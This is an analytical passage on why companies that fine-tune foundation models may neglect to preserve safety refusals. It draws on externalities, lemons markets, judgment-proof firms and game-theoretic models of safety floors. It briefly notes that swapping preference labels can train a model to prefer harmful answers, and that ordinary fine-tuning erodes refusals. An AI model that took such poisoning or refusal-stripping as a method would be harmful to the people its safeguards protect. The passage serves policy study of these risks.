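Developers have reasons to keep their safety data private, since it may help competitors and can be dangerous. A preference pair often contains a harmful answer marked as the worse one, and anyone who swaps the labels can train a model to prefer the harmful answer. But a developer that hosts fine-tuning can use its safety data without publishing it. It can mix a few hundred examples into each customer's training run, as Alssum and colleagues did when they added 250 to a customer's 5,000. The extra computing would cost very little, but the developer would have to deal with customers whose models had become worse at their tasks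 or too quick to refuse.

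## Why would a customizer skip the work?

Suppose a year of retention work would cost the clinic software firm $40,000, a little more than the lower estimate in the previous section. Suppose also that the work would cut the assistant's yearly chance of contributing to a $10 million disaster, such as a string of poisonings, from 3% to 1%. The work would then reduce expected harm by 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, for a net social gain of $160,000.

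The firm makes a different calculation. Let $C$ be the cost of the work, $H$ the expected harm that it avoids, and $s$ the share of that harm that would fall on the firm itself, through damages, lost customers or repairs. A firm that cares only about profit does the work if

$$C < sH$$

If the firm bears 15% of the harm, the work saves it $30,000. That is less than the $40,000 the work costs, so the firm skips it and society loses the $160,000 gain. The work would save the firm money only if the firm bore more than 20% of the harm.

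The economics of accidents starts from the same trade-off. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimizes $x + p(x)\ell$, where $x$ is the cost of care, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident given that care, and $\ell$ the loss if one happens. In the clinic example, the only choice is whether to do the work. The example's numbers are invented because good estimates of $H$ and $s$ for customized models don't seem to exist.

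A safer product may also sell better. If this adds profit $R$, the condition becomes $C < sH + R$. So a firm may skip worthwhile work because $s$ and $R$ are small, because it underestimates $H$, or because something other than the work itself, such as a deadline, raises $C$.

### Harm to outsiders

When the assistant helps someone poison a relative, neither the firm nor the clinic suffers the main loss. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The idea goes back to Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that businesses do too much of whatever harms people they don't have to compensate.

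This reason applies best to deliberate misuse. It applies less well when the victim is the clinic's own patient, because a patient who gets dangerous advice may complain or leave, and the clinic may then cancel its subscription.

Software developers' answers show some sign of this difference. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models and surveyed 86. Respondents tested for bad model behaviour more often than for misuse, with average scores of 3.22 and 2.94 on a four-point scale. Of eight kinds of failure, they rated irresponsible use by customers the least important, though it still scored 4.21 out of 5. Yet irresponsible use figured in 30.9% of the 874 incidents the team took from a public database, and malicious use in 27.7%. An externality would produce this pattern, but the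 gaps in the survey are small, and developers may also test less for misuse because it is harder to test for.

### Buyers who cannot see safety

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example is used cars, the bad ones being lemons. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. Cutting the price drives out the better cars among those that remain, and the same problem returns at every price, so no cars are sold even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

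A clinic choosing between two assistants can compare their prices and read sample drafts. It can't see that one supplier spent $40,000 on preserving the model's refusals and the other spent nothing, so the careful supplier can't charge more, and $R$ is close to zero.

Suppliers on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, can try to tell buyers about a model's quality on its model card, a page that describes the model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's own chat version. One derivative whose card mentions content safety scored 14.2 points lower on safety than Meta's version, while another whose card has no safety note scored 6.2 points higher. The first may have started from the raw Llama model, which scored about as low, but a buyer who relied on the safety notes would still have picked the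 less safe one.

Akerlof's account of the used-car market only partly fits customized models. His sellers know the quality of what they are selling, but many customizers don't. When buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, trade continues in his account, which is closer to what happens here, since clinics keep buying assistants but nobody pays for refusals. A car's owner also learns its quality by driving it, whereas a clinic may go years without a dangerous request that would test its assistant. And because much of the harm falls on outsiders, even a fully informed clinic would pay for only part of the benefit of refusals.

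Better labels may help with the qualities buyers care about. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulated a lemons market in which people chose whether to adopt AI systems, and some of the bad systems had the same measured accuracy as the good ones. It concludes that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if low-accuracy labels reliably identify the lemons. But an accuracy badge would do little for the clinic, since an assistant can lose its refusals and still write accurate replies.

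### Firms with too little to lose

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. That person can lose at most $30,000, so the threat of the larger sum has no extra effect.

If the clinic firm has $1.5 million in assets and causes a $10 million disaster, it can pay only 15% of the damages, even if every victim sues and wins. Its limited assets alone would therefore produce the 15% share in the opening example. In Shavell's model of strict liability, where an injurer pays regardless of how careful it was, firms with few enough assets take no care.

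The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. In the example, a firm that skips the work has a 3% chance of losing its $1.5 million, an expected loss of $45,000. Doing the work removes that expected loss, so it is worth its $40,000 cost. Under strict liability, the work only cuts the chance from 3% to 1%, which saves $30,000. But the negligence rule helps only if a court treats retention work as part of proper care and can tell whether the firm did it.

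A firm with few assets also has less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it could never pay. Legislators can require firms to hold minimum assets or buy insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out some firms that ought to operate.

This reason applies to start-ups and to individuals who publish models from home, but hardly to a large bank or a hospital chain. It also doesn't explain carelessness about small harms, since a firm with $1.5 million can pay a $50,000 claim in full.

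### Trust in the developer

Half of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on other companies to prevent failures in the models, datasets or services those companies supplied. One said that many people choose Meta and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

Trusting the developer's reputation is fairly reasonable for someone who uses a model unchanged. Akerlof lists brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because customers can punish a brand that disappoints them. But a developer's reputation is based on the model it tested, and the customizer has since changed that model.

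The shared name also creates a free-rider problem. Akerlof observes that when buyers judge by a group's average, the rewards for good quality go mostly to the group. If clinics trust anything built on a famous model, a careful customizer improves the model's reputation for competing customizers too, and part of the damage from a careless one falls on the developer and the other customizers. The effect is weaker if the clinic sees only the customizer's brand and doesn't know which model is underneath.

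### Not knowing that anything was lost

Fraser and colleagues judge that most well-meaning companies are unaware of the loss of safety behaviour. This is plausible, but it isn't based on a survey. Technical results show how easily a company could be wrong. Nakao and Takemoto found that the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, broke safety rules more often than its general-purpose counterpart, while the 27-billion-parameter version broke them less often. A company that read about the larger model but used the smaller one would wrongly expect it to be safer than the general-purpose version.

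Accuracy scores can be misleading too. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version of itself. The fine-tuned model did worse on all six safety measures, which included handling contradictions and treating demographic groups alike.

Sources disagree somewhat about who should find these losses. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring and repairing them, calls the company that did the fine-tuning the party best placed to do both. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, caution that such companies may lack the access or information to identify the risks they have created. Both views have merit, because a company needs no inside knowledge to run the same questions through the original and customized models,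 but may need a good deal to decide which questions matter or to repair a closed model.

A firm may also choose not to measure how much safety its model has lost. In the economics of information, a test is worth paying for only if its result could change what the buyer does. A firm that bears 15% of the harm would skip the $40,000 of work even if it knew the exact loss, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

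Information matters to a firm that bears half the harm. If the firm thinks the work would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, it expects to save $25,000 and skips the work. If it learns that the true figure is $200,000, it expects to save $100,000 and does the work.

### Deadlines

Delay adds to the cost of the work. If each week of delay costs the clinic firm $5,000 in profit, eight weeks of human labelling add $40,000 and double the total cost. The firm would then save money by doing the work only if it bore more than 40% of the harm, instead of 20%.

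Part of that extra cost isn't a cost to society. If a rival serves the clinics in the meantime, the firm's lost profit is largely the rival's gain, so competition can make safety work look more expensive to a firm than it is for society.

Dataversity, a site for data professionals, reports that nearly 45% of survey respondents, and 56% of technical leaders, named pressure to move quickly as the main obstacle to governing AI. The figures appear to come from a Gradient Flow survey (2025) that analysed responses from 316 people at firms working with generative AI. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 74% agreed that a shortage of money and time made failures harder to deal with, and 83% agreed that a shortage of staff did.

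These pressures are a good explanation for skipping a long labelling project but a poor one for skipping a test of a few hundred questions, which a firm could run and grade automatically while it finishes the rest of the product.

### What customizers report doing

There seems to be no survey limited to companies that fine-tune models, so the share that tests for lost safety behaviour is unknown. Gao and colleagues' work is the nearest substitute, but it covers everyone who builds on pre-trained models and excludes strictly safety-critical fields.

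In one study, 14 of 16 interviewees said they tested for AI failures, and only 16% of survey respondents gave low priority to testing for bad model behaviour. But the tests varied widely. Some people combined automatic scoring with human review, while one described picking a few questions at random to see whether the answers were safe. The study lists no practice that compares safety before and after fine-tuning. People may also exaggerate their diligence to researchers.

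The evidence from public repositories is less flattering. Han and Takahashi collected fine-tuned models and add-ons from Hugging Face, filtered their model cards by keyword, and had a language model judge what each remaining card documented. The table gives the number of cards that passed, also as a percentage of all the models and add-ons collected.

| Original models | Derivatives | Task described | Training data described | Safety mentioned |
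|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four families of 1–2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 1,067 (40%) | 362 (13%) | 147 (5.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 1,878 (56%) | 815 (24%) | 324 (9.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 101 (77%) | 57 (43%) | 12 (9.1%) |

The share that reports an actual safety test is probably lower still, because a card passed if it described any safety-related intention or measure, and the judging model counted even the deliberate removal of refusals. But a customizer may run a test and not publish it, and the judging model may have missed some. Students and hobbyists also probably made many of these models, while a company like the clinic firm would keep its model private. The figures are therefore weak evidence about commercial practice, though they are good evidence about what strangers can learn from a public derivative.

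Safety reporting is more common in broader samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. Many of these contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe any testing. Both samples include models from large developers, so they are weak evidence about customizers.

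Chae and colleagues also found almost no relation between a model's downloads and the depth of its safety and governance documentation. This suggests that users don't reward disclosure, as the lemons argument predicts. An older experiment gives mild evidence to the contrary. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. Those cards covered all aspects of the models, so users may have been responding to clearer instructions rather than to safety information.

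### What pushes the other way

Sometimes the customizer's own losses are enough to justify the work. Suppose a company fine-tunes a coding assistant for its own engineers, and the assistant becomes more likely to run destructive commands. If it deletes the company's database, the company bears nearly all the harm. If the company's share is 90%, the $40,000 of work in the example would save it $180,000.

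Reputation can have a similar effect on a firm with a valuable name. A bank whose chatbot explains how to launder money may lose customers in unrelated parts of its business. But reputation has this effect only if the public hears about the failure and connects it to the firm. That is more likely when a user posts an embarrassing screenshot than when a killer uses the assistant to plan a poisoning and never mentions it.

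A single large customer can also change the decision. If a hospital chain that would bring the clinic firm $15,000 a year in profit refuses to buy without evidence of retention work, the firm's benefit from the work rises from $30,000 to $45,000, which is more than the work costs.

Hospitals do test what they buy, at least for predictive AI, such as software that estimates which patients will deteriorate. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used such tools, according to the US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated tools for accuracy, 74% evaluated for bias and 79% monitored tools after launch, though fewer did so for all or most of their tools. In earlier data reported by MedTech Dive, hospitals that built their own models were more likely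 to test them locally, perhaps because they had the staff.

A hospital that checks a customized model for accuracy and bias could easily miss that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests. Still, the figures show that professional buyers will pay for testing when they know what to look for, and a hospital could add a few hundred dangerous questions to its checks at little cost.

Buyers that fear their industry's regulator, such as clinics, have a reason to demand evidence of safety from their suppliers. Stanford HAI (2026), in its annual AI Index, reports that only 12% of organizations now say regulation has no influence on them, down from 17%. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that companies along the supply chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, and some don't know that they have created any. A clinic may therefore be responsible for a risk that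 nobody has told it about.

### When a refusal is worth losing

Some customizers deliberately loosen refusals for good reasons. A toxicologist needs to know which doses are lethal, and a company that runs security tests for its clients needs working examples of attacks. If the original model refuses these requests, keeping the refusals does harm, and $H$ is negative for retention work that restores them.

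Ordinary fine-tuning can loosen a model's restrictions in both useful and harmful ways. One coding model in Han and Takahashi's audit scored 3.1 points lower on safety than Meta's chat version but 12.6 points higher on accepting harmless requests. A model for assessing cyber threats lost 2.0 points on safety, gained 10.3 on accepting harmless requests and became 16.2 points safer on tests of cyber misuse. Both models would count as failures if judged only by a single safety score.

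To tell a deliberate change from an accident, a customizer has to decide in advance which refusals to remove and then test the rest. A hospital's toxicology assistant should answer a doctor's question about a lethal dose of paracetamol. If it has also started writing phishing emails, the hospital didn't intend that change.

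## How would a developer and a customizer split the cost, and what do safety floors change?

How much the clinic firm needs to spend on safety depends partly on how much the developer has already done. The developer, in turn, may spend more or less depending on what it expects such firms to do later. Three recent models apply game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, to foundation models. Two of them include safety floors, or legal minimum levels of safety, and their results differ on whether a floor can make products less safe.

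The models all predict what profit-seeking companies would do under stated assumptions. None uses measurements of real companies, so how reliable the predictions are depends a good deal on whether the assumptions fit.

### Splitting the revenue, then doing the work

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe a developer and a customizer that build one product in three steps:

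1. They agree on how to split the product's revenue. The developer will get a share $\delta$ and the customizer the rest.
2. The developer brings the model to a certain level of quality, at its own expense.
3. The customizer improves the model further, also at its own expense, and sells the product.

If they can't agree on a split, neither earns anything.

In the 2023 paper, quality means performance, but the game works the same way for safety if buyers pay more for a safer product. Let $x$ be the safety that the developer provides and $y$ the safety that the customizer adds, and suppose that each unit of final safety brings in one unit of revenue. If costs rise with the square of the work, the two profits are

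$$\text{developer: } \delta(x+y) - c_d x^2 \qquad \text{customizer: } (1-\delta)(x+y) - c_c y^2$$

where $c_d$ and $c_c$ measure how expensive the work is for each company. Squared costs make the first improvements cheap and later ones more and more expensive.

The customizer moves last and takes $x$ as given. Another unit of safety would bring it $1-\delta$ in revenue and cost it $2c_c y$, so it adds safety until the two are equal, at $y = (1-\delta)/(2c_c)$. The developer can predict that the customizer will add this amount whatever $x$ is, so by the same reasoning it chooses $x = \delta/(2c_d)$.

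Suppose both cost figures are 1 and the companies split the revenue in half. Each then provides 0.25 of safety and spends $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. Final safety is 0.50, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue and nets 0.1875.

A single company that owned both businesses would provide 0.5 at each stage, reach a safety level of 1, and earn a profit of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the two separate companies together. Separate companies provide less because each pays all of its own costs but gives away half of the revenue its work brings in.

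A developer with enough bargaining power to take all the revenue can earn more by sharing it. Suppose safety work costs the customizer half as much as it costs the developer, so that $c_c = 0.5$. The developer would net 0.25 if it took everything, because the customizer would add nothing, but 0.33 if it took two-thirds. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which shares revenue with the makers of iPhone apps because the apps make the phone more valuable. Under most of the standard bargaining rules they examine, both companies get a share even when one has far higher costs than the other.

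When a developer serves many customizers, Laufer and colleagues sort them into contributors, which improve the model before selling it; free-riders, which sell it unchanged; and abstainers, which don't sell it. A customizer contributes if its share of the revenue covers its fixed costs and a first improvement would earn more than it costs. The clinic firm could be a contributor on performance and a free-rider on safety, paying for better replies because clinics notice them but relying on whatever refusals the developer supplied.

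The main weakness of applying the game to safety is that clinics may not be able to tell a safe assistant from an unsafe one. If they can't, extra safety brings in hardly any revenue, and in the model both companies then provide very little safety, however they split the income.

### How a weak floor can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator to the game. Before the companies act, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the customizer's finished product, or both. A company that can't make a profit while meeting its floor leaves the market.

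In the example with equal costs and an even split, final safety is 0.50 without any rule. Suppose the regulator requires the customizer's product to reach 0.49, which the companies already exceed, and asks nothing of the developer. The developer can now provide nothing, so the customizer has to reach 0.49 alone, at a cost of $0.49^2 = 0.2401$. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, leaving a profit of 0.0049. This is slightly better than leaving the market, so the customizer complies. The developer collects 0.245 without spending anything, up from the 0.1875 it earned before, and final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49.

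Without the floor, this strategy would hurt the developer. If the developer provided nothing, the customizer would still add only 0.25, and the developer's revenue would fall by half. The floor prevents this loss by forcing the customizer to make up the shortfall.

In this example, the developer profits from cutting its investment to zero when the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50, and final safety then falls to the level of the floor. A floor of 0.49 does little damage, but a floor of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38, nearly a quarter below the level with no rule. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its investment, so nothing changes. A floor above 0.50 raises safety because the customizer has to reach a higher level than before.

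The companies might renegotiate once they know about the floor. In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, they choose the revenue split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer then takes almost 88% of the revenue and provides 0.245 of safety, the customizer just breaks even, and final safety is still 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues prove that the result in the example holds generally. In any game of this form with squared costs, if both companies get some revenue, there is a floor below the safety level they would reach unregulated that makes the product less safe when it applies to the customizer alone. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the customizer keeps most of the revenue, because the developer then contributes little safety that it could withdraw.

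In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. A supplier that knows every restaurant will inspect its deliveries has less reason to check them itself.

### Floors on both companies

The same example comes out very differently under other floors. In every row of the table, the companies split the revenue in half.

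| Floor | Final safety | Developer spends | Customizer spends | Developer nets | Customizer nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the customizer | 0.49 | 0 | 0.2401 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the customizer | 1.00 | 0.0858 | 0.5000 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.75 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the customizer | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

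A strict floor on the customizer alone produces a safe product, but the customizer pays most of the cost and makes no profit. The developer contributes only enough to keep it in business. A floor on the developer alone never backfires. In this example, though, it costs the developer a third of its profit and benefits the customizer, even though the customizer adds no more safety than before.

When both companies must meet a safety floor, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than without a rule. They gain even though the rule only takes options away and they were already free to do the same work without it.

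Neither can rely on the other's promise. Suppose they agree to provide 0.5 each, and the developer goes first and keeps its word. The customizer, moving last, would net 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5 but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. If the customizer breaks its promise, the developer nets 0.125, which is less than it would have netted without an agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't provide 0.5.

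The pair of floors is what economists call a commitment device, something that makes such a promise believable. Together the companies would pay up to 0.125 for the floors, the difference between their combined profits with and without them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. Companies also have other reasons to ask for it, such as putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

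A second theorem generalizes this example too. If a rule sets the developer's minimum a small amount $\epsilon$ above the level it would otherwise choose, and the final product's minimum $2\epsilon$ above its level without the rule, each company has to add $\epsilon$ of safety. In the worked example, each receives an extra $\epsilon$ in revenue and pays an extra $0.5\epsilon + \epsilon^2$ in costs, so it gains $0.5\epsilon - \epsilon^2$. The gain is largest when $\epsilon$ is 0.25, which gives the floors in the last row of the table. If $\epsilon$ is above 0.5, both companies are worse off than without the floors.

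### How much weight the result can bear

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), the final version of the same work, models companies that can invest in performance as well as safety. If costs are squared and the companies would invest in both without a rule, backfiring still always occurs unless safety work makes performance work much more expensive. Mutually beneficial floors exist under similar conditions, except that raising both floors may not increase profits when safety and performance work make each other much cheaper.

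They also solved 49,686 versions of one such game, with different floors and revenue splits, and looked at what happens when the companies bargain over the split. Some floors were harmful under all three bargaining rules they tried, but only in a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. Mutually beneficial floors covered a wider range. The risk of backfiring is therefore a reason for caution about floors that are too low and apply mainly to customizers, not a good argument against floors in general.

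Laufer and colleagues point out that a safety floor can't backfire if the companies would invest only in performance without one. If buyers don't pay for refusals, a customizer may invest almost nothing in them without regulation, and the developer may be paying for safety training for other reasons, such as its reputation. Those reasons would remain even if the law made customizers make up any shortfall in safety.

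Many developers also sell one model to thousands of customers. A floor that applied only to medical software would give a developer little reason to neglect safety if the same model served schools, banks and the general public. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between developers could also help, because a customizer facing a floor would prefer a model that needed less work to meet it.

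There are few real examples of backfiring, where a weak safety rule makes an activity more dangerous than no rule would. Laufer and colleagues offer Amazon's delivery contractors as a possible parallel. Investigations documented that these firms were involved in fatal crashes and that Amazon put pressure on them through strict policies. Amazon denied liability, arguing that the contractors were responsible. Labour regulators have responded to such arrangements by advocating "joint employment", under which several companies share duties towards the same workers. The case shows a large company pushing responsibility onto smaller ones, but it doesn't show that a weak safety rule backfired.

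The authors themselves describe their findings as proof that certain outcomes are possible, and caution against reading them as policy prescriptions.

### One developer and many competing customizers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a larger market, in which a single developer supplies several customizers that compete for the same buyers, and finds that floors never make the final products less safe. The developer first decides how many safety examples to collect. Each customizer then bargains with the developer over a fee, decides how many safety examples of its own to add, and then chooses how much to sell.

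Safety matters to the customizers because accidents cost them money, through fines or a damaged reputation. A customizer's cost for each unit it sells is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $k$ is the number of examples the customizer collects and $n$ measures the developer's examples. The exponent $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general examples carry over to the customizer's task. The term $a$ is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, $b$ measures how expensive accidents caused by too little training are, and $\beta$ describes how quickly more data prevents them.

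If each of its own examples costs $\lambda$, a customizer keeps collecting until another one would cost more than it saves. The result is

$$k^* = \max(0,\ k_m - n^{\rho}), \qquad k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $A$ measures how strongly the customizer's profit depends on its costs. In effect, $k_m$ is a target. The customizer counts what the developer has supplied and makes up the rest.

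Suppose the target is 1,000 and $\rho$ is 0.5. If the developer collects 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 of the customizer's own, and the customizer collects 900. If the developer collects 250,000, they are worth 500, and the customizer collects 500. The product is equally safe in both cases, and the developer's extra work only saves the customizer money. Safety rises only if the developer collects more than a million examples, in which case the customizer collects none.

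#### Why the developer does too little

One set of developer examples helps every customizer, so a developer with enough customers may do all the work. But it usually does less than would be best for the industry, because it receives only part of the benefit. The developer has already paid for the examples by the time a customizer negotiates its fee, so the customizer keeps some of the savings from them.

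Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.5, the developer and each customizer have equal bargaining power, and customizers still do part of the work. If customizers pay a subscription, which covers the developer's running costs plus a fixed sum, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects only a quarter as many examples as would maximize the industry's total profit.

A per-token fee widens the gap because it raises the cost of every additional sale, so customizers sell less and there is less profit to share. With ten customizers whose products are partly interchangeable (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the developer would collect only about a sixth of the best number. Together, the customizers would gain from paying the developer to do more, but each bargains separately and none has a reason to pay for the others.

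#### Why customizers may do too much, or too little

Competition has the opposite effect on customizers. A customizer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, although much of it only moves from one company to another within the industry. If $\beta$ is 1, the same ten customizers aim for twice as much safety as would maximize their industry's profit.

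Industry profit is a poor measure of how much safety society needs. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds the benefit consumers get from buying the products, and by that measure the ten customizers overspend on safety by only about 3%. Even this measure leaves out direct harm to consumers.

Tsoy adds that harm to the model in an appendix, and the conclusion can reverse. If consumers lose as much from preventable accidents as the customizers do, and are not compensated, the ten customizers aim for about a quarter too little safety. Harm to people who are not consumers of the clinic's assistant, such as a poisoned relative, would widen the gap. Competition may therefore push customizers to provide more safety than their industry would like, but still less than the public needs.

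#### Floors, fines and subsidies

In this model, a floor on the finished product changes nothing if it is below the customizers' target, but a higher floor makes them collect more examples. If the target is 1,000, the developer's examples are worth 500, and the regulator sets the floor at 1,500, each customizer has to collect 1,000 instead of 500. The developer doesn't cut its own investment, because that would raise its customers' compliance costs and reduce the fees they will pay. The floor still lowers those fees somewhat, so the developer bears part of the cost even though the floor formally applies only to customizers.

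A floor on the developer never reduces total safety either, but may not increase it. As long as customizers still collect some examples, they do less themselves when the developer does better work. A moderate floor then saves the industry money without making the product safer. A floor that is too strict could drive the developer out of the market or lead customizers to stop using the model.

Fines for accidents raise $b$ and with it the target, but they reduce profits and could slow adoption. Subsidies avoid that problem at public expense, and their effect depends on who gets them. If customizers are still doing some of the work, subsidizing them increases safety. When $\beta$ is 1, halving the price of their examples raises the target by 41%. Subsidizing the developer instead would mainly shift work from the customizers to the developer. It could still reduce the industry's total costs,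 and Tsoy suggests paying for part of that subsidy with a tax on the companies that benefit. Once customizers have stopped collecting examples, only a subsidy to the developer makes products safer.

If the law moves part of the existing liability for accidents from customizers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and everyone's investment and profit stay the same. This assumes that the developer and each customizer also negotiate how much safety work the customizer will do, and that both can pay the damages.

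The model is also limited to common, smaller failures that become rarer as safety data grows, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce floors perfectly, that customizers have similar costs, and that access to the foundation model doesn't let one customizer drive the others out of business. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the foundation model less useful, because companies mix in enough general data to prevent that. The clinic firm may struggle to do this, because extra safety examples have often made models refuse harmless questions.

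### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues using simple squared costs and leaving out competition between customizers and the details of bargaining. The bargaining explanation is not very convincing, since they do let the companies bargain over the split and still find backfiring. Two other differences seem to matter more.

The effect of a safety floor depends partly on how a customizer reacts to a worse model. In the game with squared costs, the customizer adds the same 0.25 of safety whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts its work makes the final product less safe and loses revenue. A floor forces the customizer to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, customizers do this even without a floor because they aim for a fixed target, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to cut its work.

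Which reaction is more realistic depends on what safety work costs. The price of a human label is about the same for the first example and the ten-thousandth, and the first few hundred examples usually do the most good, which is close to Tsoy's model. But the total cost also includes damage to the product, which can grow quickly, as Bianchi and colleagues found when they added too many safety examples. Such rising costs are closer to the squared costs of Laufer and colleagues. A customizer also has to notice a gap before filling it, so a firm that never tests refusals won't respond to a worse model at all.

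The other difference is when the companies settle the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix the split before either invests, so the developer's share of revenue doesn't fall when the customizer has to spend more on compliance. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has invested, and a customizer facing a large compliance bill will pay a lower fee. A hospital chain that renegotiates a large contract every year may be in the same position as Tsoy's customizer. The clinic firm probably isn't, if it pays a list price that the developer sets for thousands of customers. The developer would then notice the firm's extra costs only if enough small customers used the model less or left.

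So a safety floor seems most likely to backfire when customizers are small, pay fixed prices, and do no safety work beyond what the law requires. Many customizers of foundation models may fit that description. But they would also do the least safety work without a floor, so a high enough floor could improve their products the most.

### When customization destroys safety

In all three models, customization can only add to what the developer provided. The customizer's final level in the game can't be lower than the developer's, and the developer's contribution $n^\rho$ in Tsoy's formula reaches every customizer intact. But fine-tuning on harmless data can remove much of a foundation model's safety behaviour. The 2026 paper by Laufer and colleagues cites the experiments by Qi and colleagues on this, but its model doesn't allow for such a loss.

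It is easy to extend the no-rule example to include one. None of the papers makes the following calculation, and the size of the loss is invented. Suppose that customization destroys 40% of the safety that the developer provided. With an even split, the developer's profit becomes

$$0.5\,(0.6x + y) - x^2$$

Each unit of safety the developer provides now brings it only 0.3 in revenue instead of 0.5, so its best investment falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The customizer still adds 0.25, so final safety is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.34$, down from 0.50.

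If the developer had kept investing 0.25, final safety would have been 0.40. So 0.10 of the drop comes directly from the damage, and another 0.06 comes from the developer investing less because customers will partly undo its work. Because the two effects multiply, the developer's contribution to the final product is proportional to the square of the share that survives. If 60% survives, its contribution is 36% of what it was, and if 40% survives, it is 16%.

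The loss also changes what floors do. The floor of 0.49 on the customizer alone, which backfired before, now raises safety from 0.34 to 0.49. The developer still provides nothing and the customizer still pays for everything, but safety without the floor was lower to begin with. Only floors between 0.295 and 0.34 now backfire. But floors of 0.5 and 1 on the two companies no longer benefit both, because the customizer would have to make up for the loss as well as add its own share, and its profit would fall from 0.1075 to 0.01. A regulator that ignored the loss could therefore set floors that were too expensive for customizers.

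Retention work raises the commitment problem again. Suppose the customizer could prevent the whole loss by spending 0.10. Even if the developer had invested 0.25, the work would save 0.10 of safety but bring the customizer only 0.05 in revenue, so the customizer wouldn't do it. The developer would have to invest 0.5 to change that decision, which would cost the developer more than it gained.

If a rule required the retention work, the developer would go back to investing 0.25 and final safety would return to 0.50. The developer's profit would rise by 0.04, from 0.1475 to 0.1875, while the customizer's would fall by 0.02, from 0.1075 to 0.0875. If the developer paid 0.03 of the 0.10 bill, both would be better off than without the rule. The exact figures mean little, but the reason for sharing the bill is more general, because the developer gets part of the benefit when the customizer preserves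 what the developer built.

Adding the same loss to Tsoy's model gives a less worrying result, provided customizers know about the loss. Suppose the developer's examples would normally be worth 500 but are worth only 300 after customization. A customizer with a target of 1,000 then collects 700 of its own instead of 500. The product is as safe as before, but the customizer pays more. The developer then has less reason to invest. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it collects only 36% as many examples as before, so customizers have to collect even more.

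A customizer that doesn't know about the loss doesn't correct for it. It collects 500 examples, believes it has reached 1,000, and ends up with the equivalent of 800. Customizers in the models always know how safe their products are, but the clinic firm would know only if it tested the assistant after training it.

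## How do contracts and insurance move the cost?

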